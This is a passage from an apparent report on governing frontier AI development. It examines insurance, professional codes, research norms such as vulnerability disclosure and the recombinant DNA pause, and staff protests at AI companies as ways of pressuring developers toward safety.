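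In 2021, however, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Its researchers finished before insurers' toughest requirements had spread, so their conclusion applies better to the market before ransomware than after it.

Insurers also had trouble verifying the answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication but had it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Such a case may scare other clients into answering honestly, but the insurer discovered the missing control only after criminals had exploited it.

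Renewal dates could provide a better test. A company that renewed in January 2021 may have faced the new requirements many months later than a similar one that renewed in July. If the requirements worked, the July company's attack rate should have fallen first. Researchers would need insurers' confidential records to check this.

Prices were falling again by mid-2023 as more insurers competed for clients. Trout warns that insurers tend to put less effort into prevention when this happens. An insurer that requires an inconvenient control can lose the client to one that doesn't.

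### Nuclear power's inspectors

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many borrowed from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. They watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and give the plant a rating from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but presents them to the industry's chief executives, so they know which of their peers are running poor plants.

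The ratings also affect premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the operators that covers damage to the plants. A separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public. According to Trout, it keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, inspects plants and uses a score from those inspections to adjust each operator's premium.

Nuclear operators had much of their own property at stake. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, while insurers paid about $70 million for the public's claims and related legal costs. Even an operator that cared nothing for its neighbours therefore had reason to avoid another such accident. AI developers have less of this incentive, because a frontier model that helped someone attack a power grid would not damage its developer's own buildings.

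INPO also relied on a regulator that could close plants. For years INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the two top executives left soon afterwards. The letter was effective largely because the plant was already earning nothing. Emergency shutdowns across the industry fell steeply during the 1980s, but inspections, premiums, new regulation and the memory of Three Mile Island all helped to reduce them, so the share due to insurance is unclear and probably small.

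*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. AI and nuclear power could both cause rare and very large disasters. But in the 1980s most US electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an operator lost little by showing a visiting engineer how it ran its plant. By contrast, an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn valuable secrets. The nuclear inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like, while AI developers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe.

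### The new AI exclusions

Most business policies written before 2026 didn't mention AI. A company whose chatbot defamed someone could argue that its general-liability policy covered defamation, whatever the cause. Insurers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in the 2010s. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring policies to state whether they covered cyber losses, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow.

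In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, made three generative-AI exclusions available for general-liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what they exclude.

| Form | Losses it excludes when generative AI causes them |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy |
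| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for a company's products and completed work |

Insurers can choose whether to add one of these forms to a policy. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write them, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on coverage disputes, had seen more insurers file for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. These requests show interest, but the insurers may never use the exclusions.

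WR Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes claims arising from almost any use or development of AI, including failure to detect that someone else's content was AI-generated. A directors' policy with that wording would be nearly useless to OpenAI, since almost any lawsuit against its directors would involve AI.

A blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so a client can't regain cover by improving its practices. The OECD article argues that insurers should instead make good AI risk management a condition of full cover, and says cyber insurers raised standards for everyone in this way. The cyber evidence partly supports that argument, though less than the article assumes. Cyber underwriters also knew which controls to ask about, such as multi-factor authentication, and this may be less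 clear for AI.

### Firms that use AI

An exclusion in a retailer's policy mostly concerns the retailer's own use of AI. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* lists ordinary examples, such as a hiring tool that discriminates or staff who paste confidential data into a chatbot. The wording of the victim's lawsuit determines which policy pays. The hiring case would fall under employment cover and the leaked data under cyber cover. Insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a company can hold four policies and find that none covers a particular loss. Cyber policies have remained the most dependable, and some now expressly cover deepfake fraud.

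Several companies sell cover designed for AI:

- Munich Re, a German company that also insures other insurers, has backed AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018. If a supplier promises that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments and it catches fewer, Munich Re can reimburse the compensation that the supplier owes.
- Armilla, a Canadian start-up, assesses a model and offers cover through Lloyd's insurers for losses when the model performs much worse than it did in the assessment.
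- Testudo covers companies that use other firms' generative AI against lawsuits over what it produces.
- AIUC sells cover to makers of AI agents that meet its AIUC-1 standard.

Fenwick describes this kind of insurance as still at an early stage and not widely adopted.

Insurers of AI users could press frontier developers indirectly. An insurer might charge a law firm less for using a model that invents fewer court cases, which would give the firm another reason to prefer that model. Insurers have begun to consider a company's AI practices when deciding whether to cover it, according to *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. But people in the industry expect a standard approach to take some time. Any such pressure will depend on the claims insurers receive. So far, most AI lawsuits have concerned intellectual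 property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities, according to McMullin. Insurers will ask about those risks long before they ask how well a developer protects its model weights.

Insurers also fear having so many clients depend on a few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $30 million in a year. But if all 1,000 clients use the same model and one flaw hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the $1 billion year could bankrupt the insurer. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford for an AI provider to make a mistake that becomes a "systemic, correlated,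 aggregated risk".

### What frontier developers hold

AI developers carry ordinary insurance. Trout notes that they can hardly sell to large businesses without general-liability and cyber policies, so their customers enforce the insurance requirement. Brokers generally expected policies already held by developers and their customers to cover most of the AI losses seen by 2025, such as those from invented facts and copyright claims.

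But the policies are small compared with the claims. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks (Criddle and Harris (2025), in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). One person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI had considered setting investors' money aside for claims and had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that covers only its owner. It told the newspaper it did not have one. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyber attacks.

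Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had trained models on pirated copies of their books. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to its IPO prospectus (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The prospectus also disclosed rising costs for directors' insurance and unlimited promises to cover other parties' losses. Anthropic warned investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said that insurers might lack both the money and the expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

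Even the stated limits overstate what insurers would pay for the worst accidents. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single mistake well below the policy's total. None of these reports mentions an insurer that made OpenAI or Anthropic adopt a safety practice as a condition of cover.

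### A small policy and a very large loss

Suppose a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss for which its developer is liable. The expected cost is $50 million a year. A policy capped at $300 million, the highest figure reported for OpenAI, would cover 0.6% of the loss, so the insurer's expected cost is $0.3 million a year. Suppose also that a new safeguard would halve the chance of the loss. The table shows how much the insurer would save.

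| Policy limit | Share of the loss the insurer bears | Insurer's expected cost per year | Insurer's yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 0.6% | $0.3 million | $0.15 million |
| $2 billion | 4% | $2 million | $1 million |
| $20 billion | 40% | $20 million | $10 million |
| No limit | 100% | $50 million | $25 million |

The safeguard is worth $25 million a year in prevented losses, but an insurer with a $300 million limit can't afford to offer a discount of more than $150,000 for it. If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, the discount won't change the developer's decision. The $20 billion row is theoretical because, according to Trout, even the best-insured companies in any industry have less coverage than that.

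The premium would be much higher than $0.3 million. Insurers told Trout that they might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. A 6% premium would equal the expected payout only if a total loss occurred about once every 17 years. Insurers would charge that much because they don't know whether the annual chance of a total loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. A safeguard would lower the premium only if it changed their estimate of that chance.

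The developer would bear the other $49.7 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. It could in principle pay, although it had committed several times that amount to computing. The possibility of paying damages therefore gives a rich developer a much stronger reason to be careful than any premium does. A developer with $2 billion could lose only that much, and its victims would not be compensated for the rest.

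Trout accepts that the largest developers can probably pay for any loss that insurers could cover, but still argues for insurance because founders tend to be optimistic, managers may have left before a rare disaster happens, and a developer that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. A premium makes the developer pay this year for a remote risk. That is a reasonable argument for large policies, but a $150,000 discount is too small to influence a manager at a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

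### Compulsory and pooled cover

Trout compares two ways of making AI companies buy insurance, both of which would need legislation. The worse one would require many developers and users to hold policies of about $100 million, but would let insurers exclude some risks and let companies use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Insurers would compete to sell cheap policies that exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which have no reason to be stricter than their owners. Even a $100 million policy with no exclusions would cover just 0.2% of the loss in the example above.

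Trout's preferred rule would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and infrastructure failure, from a financially strong insurer that isn't a captive. Few insurers would sell such a policy voluntarily, and Trout expects the market to fail once coverage limits go much above $500 million. Lawmakers could threaten to make insurers share the risk through a joint association, or they could encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer.

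Going by the table, a $2 billion policy would still give the developer a discount of at most $1 million for halving the danger. The rule would matter more because insurers could refuse cover. If a developer can't legally operate without cover, a refusal would stop the whole business and put all its revenue at stake, much like losing a licence. Whether a private company should hold that power over an industry is a political question, and a mutual owned by the leading developers might use it to keep out a new competitor.

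Developers could also form a mutual without waiting for a mandate. US federal law already lets companies in the same line of business set up their own liability insurer. Five developers could each contribute $400 million, which is little more than two days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, for a total of $2 billion. If one of them caused a disaster, the other four would lose their contributions too, so each would want to know how the others protect their models. Persuading competitors to admit each other's inspectors, or to trust an independent team with their secrets, would be harder than raising the money. The most reckless developer could also refuse to join, and nobody could force it to without a law.

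Customers could demand larger policies in their contracts without legislation, but insurers would have to be willing to sell them. If eight banks asked for $5 billion of catastrophe cover, they would probably find that no insurer offers it.

An earlier proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), would copy more of the nuclear system. It recommends that developers alone be liable for AI catastrophes and near misses, even if they weren't negligent, up to a fixed limit, and that they be required to insure against that liability. Legislators would have to change liability law to do this. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar system for nuclear accidents. Each site carries about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The operators' liability is capped at the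 combined total, about $16 billion.

A limit on liability could weaken the incentives of a developer rich enough to pay more. With a $2 billion limit, the developer's expected cost from the $50 billion disaster would be $2 million a year. Under existing law, it would be $50 million multiplied by the chance that victims win in court and collect everything they are owed. The limit would therefore give the developer more reason to take care only if that chance were below 4%. Victims of an AI disaster might struggle to prove negligence or trace the harm to one model, but 4% is very low. With a $16 billion limit, as in the nuclear system, the threshold would be 32%, and the proposal would look much better.

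## Professional codes and research norms

A profession can condemn conduct that costs its members nothing, whereas an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay for. Doctors, engineers and biologists have all stopped colleagues from doing things those colleagues wanted to do. How well this works depends on what the profession can take away from someone who ignores it.

A written code states how members of a profession should behave. A licence is permission to practise, which a licensing board can withdraw. An informal norm has no official judge, but people who break it may lose their colleagues' help or respect. All three can support the same rule. For example, a medical code may forbid prescribing opioids without examining the patient, colleagues may stop sending patients to a doctor who does it, and a state board can revoke that doctor's licence.

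### Who can exclude a member

US medical boards investigate complaints, hold hearings and can suspend or revoke a licence. A doctor who loses a licence can't practise in that state, and within 24 hours an alert service notifies any other state that has licensed the doctor, according to *About Physician Discipline* from the Federation of State Medical Boards.

Enforcing professional standards takes a lot of money and staff. The Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) lists 155,303 licensed physicians and, over the year, 9,707 complaints and 445 cases sent to the state's Attorney General. Enforcement took about 77% of the board's spending, or nearly $60 million, which is around $380 per licensed physician. Physicians' renewal fees supply most of the board's income.

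Engineering has similar boards, but they cover only part of the field. Licensed engineers have an enforceable duty to protect the public, and *Licensure Exemptions*, a position statement from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argues that this duty should override all others. But NSPE notes elsewhere that 53 US states and territories exempt some engineers from licensing. One common exemption covers engineers who work in-house for a manufacturer or other business. For example, an engineer who designs a car's brakes for its manufacturer often doesn't need a licence, though one who designs a public bridge usually does.

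Software engineers could get a US licence too, but hardly any tried. NCEES, which runs the licensing exams, offered a software exam five times from 2013 and attracted 81 candidates in total. It dropped the exam after April 2019. Most employers didn't ask for the licence, so programmers had little reason to take it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, has a code of ethics but can discipline only its own members. Its penalties include a letter of admonishment, a ban from its conferences or publications and, at worst, expulsion, according to ACM's enforcement procedures. An engineer at a frontier AI developer could receive all of these penalties and keep the same job and salary. Expulsions have also been rare. Don Gotterbarn, who led the latest revision of the code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*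 (2018) that discipline under the 1992 version "didn't happen a lot". ACM keeps most proceedings confidential, so other members seldom learn what conduct it punished.

AAAI, an association of AI researchers, adapted ACM's code in 2019. Its version says members must report signs of risks that might cause harm. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it or not deploy it. Taken literally, this second rule covers every frontier model. But AAAI can only suspend or expel members, and people don't need to be members to train a model.

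Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes requiring AI engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products, which they could lose for substandard work. An engineer could then tell a manager that releasing an unsafe product would end the engineer's career, which is a stronger argument than a personal objection. Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that AI engineers should face a professional standard of care while the field is so young and its experts agree on so little. Sharma replies that licensing would push the experts to agree.

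Choi's objection is strongest for the hardest decisions. Surgeons agree that nobody should leave a sponge inside a patient, but AI researchers don't agree on what evidence shows that a model is safe to train further. A board could start with conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as concealing test results. But only a legislature can make it illegal to work without a licence, and it would also have to close the exemption for in-house engineers, which would otherwise cover most staff at a frontier developer.

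### An experiment with the ACM code

A code without penalties might still work if it made people think harder about what they were doing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked participants to imagine they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text.

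Everyone then read 11 vignettes, short descriptions of ethical dilemmas, in random order. The dilemmas included collecting users' data, honesty with customers and whether to report a problem. The researchers took most of them from questions programmers had posted online. For each one, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code had no statistically significant effect on the answers to any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether the students opened the web page with the code, and leaving out those who had barely looked at it didn't change the result. Two of the vignettes were based on real scandals, one at Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that cut pollution only during official tests, and one involving an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo. The table shows how many participants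 chose the questionable action.

| Action | Students shown the code | Other students | Professionals shown the code | Other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |
| Take company data home on a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |

Two in five professionals were willing to write the test-evading software, and the share was slightly higher among those who had seen the professional code. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance, and the results are consistent with the code causing anything from a 13-point drop in willingness to a 24-point rise. If the code had cut the share from 40% to 30%, an experiment of this size would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the change. The study therefore rules out a large effect of the code on professionals, but not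 a modest one.

Participants also saw the code only once, shortly before answering, whereas a profession tries to shape its members over years. The comparison group, too, had heard that their company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general appeal to behave well. Participants only said what they would do. No manager gave them orders, so the experiment did not test the situation in which a code might help most, when a developer already wants to refuse an order and needs a respectable reason.

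A news story may have had more influence than the code. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = .013). But the researchers didn't choose at random who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers couldn't check for the same pattern among professionals.

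Research outside computing has produced similar findings. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a 2010 review by Kish-Gephart and colleagues that combined three decades of studies, found that merely having a code of conduct had no detectable effect on unethical choices, while enforcing one was linked to far fewer of them. Moral reminders have also had disappointing results. A well-known experiment had suggested that people cheat less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but the reminder didn't reduce cheating when 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with about 4,700 participants.

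### An industry code without penalties

Companies have tried codes too. The US chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but let each company decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

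King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it is. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members.

That last result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, and they warned against concluding that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to progress that the programme didn't cause.

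Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised this method because few companies joined or left during the study, and those that join may differ from others in ways the data don't show. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the circumstances of each owner's other plants to estimate how likely a plant was to be in the programme. They also found no reduction in pollution. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9% relative to the plant's size.

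Accidents may be an exception. In a 2013 paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, the same two economists estimated that the programme made accidents about 69% less likely. A possible explanation is that accidents damage chemical companies' own plants, as they do nuclear operators', while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a code without penalties can spread useful methods but can't make a company pay to protect others.

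King later concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that they also seem to need clear, impartial checks, often by third parties (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Responsible Care added outside certification in 2002, too late for either pollution study to test it.

### The deadline for fixing software flaws

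Security researchers have created a norm that companies follow even though most of them can't expel, fine or license anyone. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing the details. The vendor fixes the flaw, customers install the update, and the researcher explains the flaw publicly. If the vendor does nothing, the researcher usually publishes anyway.

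The norm of giving vendors a deadline before publishing a security flaw grew out of a long dispute over disclosure. In the 1990s, vendors often ignored private reports, so some researchers posted flaws online at once, which forced a repair but also helped attackers. A deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw while keeping the threat of publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, settled on 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted 90 days in 2014.

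The deadline motivates even a vendor that cares only about profit. Customers rarely discover a hidden flaw themselves, so q in the first section's inequality starts close to zero. The deadline brings q close to 1 on a date the vendor knows in advance, when attackers will also be able to read about the flaw.

Arora and colleagues (2010) found that, at any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Project Zero's own figures show that vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under its deadline from 2019 to 2021, and that the average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Vendors were also improving their update systems for other reasons, so the deadline doesn't account for all of that improvement.

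The norm has drawbacks. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned fix, and Microsoft, a competitor, accused Google of putting customers at risk. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a fix.

Longpre and colleagues tried to extend the practice to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposed standard reports for flaws in AI models and legal protection for the people who find them. Outsiders could report a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, because they can find one by using the product. But the developer might not be able to fix the flaw within 90 days, since blocking one wording often leaves others that work. Outsiders also can't report a dangerous training decision if they never hear about it.

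### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists have gone further and stopped a promising line of research. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented much of the technique and whose own research would be set back at least as much as other scientists'.

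Historians know of no clear breach of the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The group agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

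Researchers relied on the informal norm alone for less than two years. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, later lost federal funding and his post as head of his division because he had used recombinant DNA in two patients abroad in 1980 without the approvals he needed.

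Fear of legislation probably helped persuade researchers and companies to accept the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA research, including companies that received no NIH money and could legally have ignored them. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT, and in 1977 Congress considered several bills but passed none. These threats came too late to explain why scientists paused their work in 1974.

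The pause was also unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories had the skills, the scientists knew one another, and they got credit for results only after publishing them. Hardly any companies had sales to lose, since Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, only in 1976. A frontier AI developer that paused today would lose revenue from the first week, and a rival could keep working without publishing anything.

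### GPT-2 and the attempt to start a release norm

In February 2019 OpenAI tried to create a norm of caution in AI. It announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers to study how convincing and detectable the text was, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

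No customer or law forced OpenAI to do this, and OpenAI couldn't make anyone else wait. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who was trying to reproduce the model, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists, built their own copy using about $50,000 worth of computing and released it in August 2019, partly to show how easy it was. Critics had already accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of keeping other researchers from checking its work.

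The nine months gave researchers time to study GPT-2, and releasing AI models in stages later became common, though it is hard to credit the norm for that. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through its own servers, which let it both watch for misuse and charge for every use. By 2026 a developer might limit an early release at the government's request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The practice was weaker where a company had no commercial reason to hold a model back, and several companies published the weights of models much more capable than GPT-2.

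### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences have more power over researchers because careers depend on publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Authors who thought this didn't apply to their work could say so. Reviewers could flag a paper for separate ethics review. Of more than 9,000 submissions, only 13 received one, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds.

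Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements. Many authors named concrete concerns, such as bias, privacy or lost jobs, but the statements varied widely in how specific they were and how much they covered harms as well as benefits. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), who collected the statements from every accepted paper, concluded that future schemes needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. An author gained little by writing a thoughtful page about misuse instead of two vague sentences, and the longer statement might even have given a reviewer something to object to.

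NeurIPS replaced the statement in 2021 with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they discussed negative effects on society. They can answer no if they give a reason. ICML, another large conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, but many authors can paste in its stock sentence stating that nothing needs special mention.

None of this shows whether the requirement changed anyone's research. Authors wrote the statements after finishing the work, when it was too late to pick a safer project. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know which projects people dropped or redesigned because they expected to write a statement, and published papers don't record that.

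NeurIPS had more success with a simpler request. In 2019 it encouraged authors to share the code behind their results. Pineau and colleagues reported that nearly 75% of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. Readers can immediately see whether a paper includes code, and authors who share it often get more citations.

### Pledges for people who build frontier models

The newest pledges for AI staff have no more force than ACM's code. OCTAI, a group at Oxford University, has published a draft oath, *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, in which people who work on AI would promise to make their work "governable" and to build with restraint. The text names nobody who would judge a breach. An oath can still matter to the person who takes it, but two engineers could sincerely swear this one and still disagree about whether to train the next model.

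Staff at frontier AI companies have organised on a large scale to petition government. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The statement doesn't commit the signatories to refuse any work. The section *Refusals, resignations and open letters by staff* covers staff protests and refusals.

Companies have signed most of the other recent pledges. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for stronger internal controls and independent audits. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December several of the same companies signed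 ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences, after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

The accord is more likely to change conduct, because auditors could discover a breach and the White House controls contracts and export licences that the companies want. A foundation that runs conferences can withhold almost nothing that a frontier developer would miss. If the White House did punish a company, though, the pressure would come from government power and have little to do with professional opinion.

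Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called for the leading developers to coordinate on safety, which he said would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*). That request is more specific than an oath. If developers agreed on what to disclose and when, a missing disclosure would be as obvious as a missed deadline for a software fix.

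### When a norm holds

Vulnerability disclosure and the recombinant DNA pause both set specific requirements. It is much easier for colleagues to agree on whether a vendor fixed a flaw by day 90, or whether a laboratory joined two kinds of DNA, than on whether someone followed a norm such as "avoid harm."

In both cases, someone outside the organisation could also penalise a breach without the organisation's consent. Project Zero can publish a flaw even if Microsoft objects, and NIH could stop a grant. OpenAI had no such power over the people copying GPT-2, and the chemical industry's association had it in theory but didn't use it. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent to NIH would be a major investor or the supplier of its computing power, but both usually profit when the developer grows faster.

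Vendors also gave up only some weeks of engineering time, and biologists delayed most of their experiments by only a few months. Developers have written comparable commitments into their frontier safety frameworks (see *How far the pressure reaches into frontier model development*), but an open-ended pause in training would require a much larger sacrifice and give each company a stronger reason to cheat.

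Peers also have to find out about a breach before they can punish it. Security researchers can take a product apart, and biologists in the 1970s learned of one another's experiments through publications and gossip. But a frontier AI developer can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders know it exists. Until then, only the developer's own staff can object.

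## Refusals, resignations and open letters by staff

Staff at a frontier developer can object early because they see its work before customers do. Engineers watch a model's abilities grow during training, and testers may find something alarming months before the company announces the model. Staff are also hard to replace, since few people have trained a frontier model. They have won several promises from their employers since 2018, but have had more trouble getting employers to keep them.

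### What staff can withhold

In the first section's example, buyers who spent $200 million a year could not make it worthwhile for a developer to accept a $300 million delay for safety work. Suppose instead that the 30 people who run the developer's largest training jobs threaten to leave unless it accepts the delay. Losing them would set the next model back two months and cost the company $500 million in profit, at $250 million a month. The company should therefore accept the delay if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that they will leave. One researcher threatening alone has much less power. If colleagues can make up the lost work in three days, the departure costs about $25 million, so the company would let the researcher leave rather than accept the delay.

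The most powerful staff revolt at a frontier AI developer so far weakened the directors who had formal authority to restrain the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees jointly threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors hadn't cited a safety dispute, but their legal duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its investors.

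### What weakens the threat

Those employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares. The sums have since grown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, a researcher who held 0.001% of the company would have $15 million in shares. If half of them hadn't vested, the researcher would forfeit $7.5 million by leaving. A precaution that cost Anthropic $300 million would cost the same researcher, as a shareholder, only about $3,000. Equity therefore gives staff a strong reason not to risk their jobs over a precaution, even though it gives them little reason to oppose one. Once their shares vest and they can sell them, though, they can afford to resign.

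Confidentiality terms make staff protests vaguer. An engineer who can't describe a test result in public can only say that something is wrong, and outsiders then have to decide whom to believe.

Job offers from rivals make a threat to resign more credible, but the company can also recruit replacements from rivals. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken a back seat, and joined Anthropic within two weeks.

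Automation may further reduce the influence of staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition on slowing automated AI development, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, they will need fewer researchers, and a mass resignation will delay them less.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google was working on it by 2017, but most of its staff found out only in early 2018. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned.

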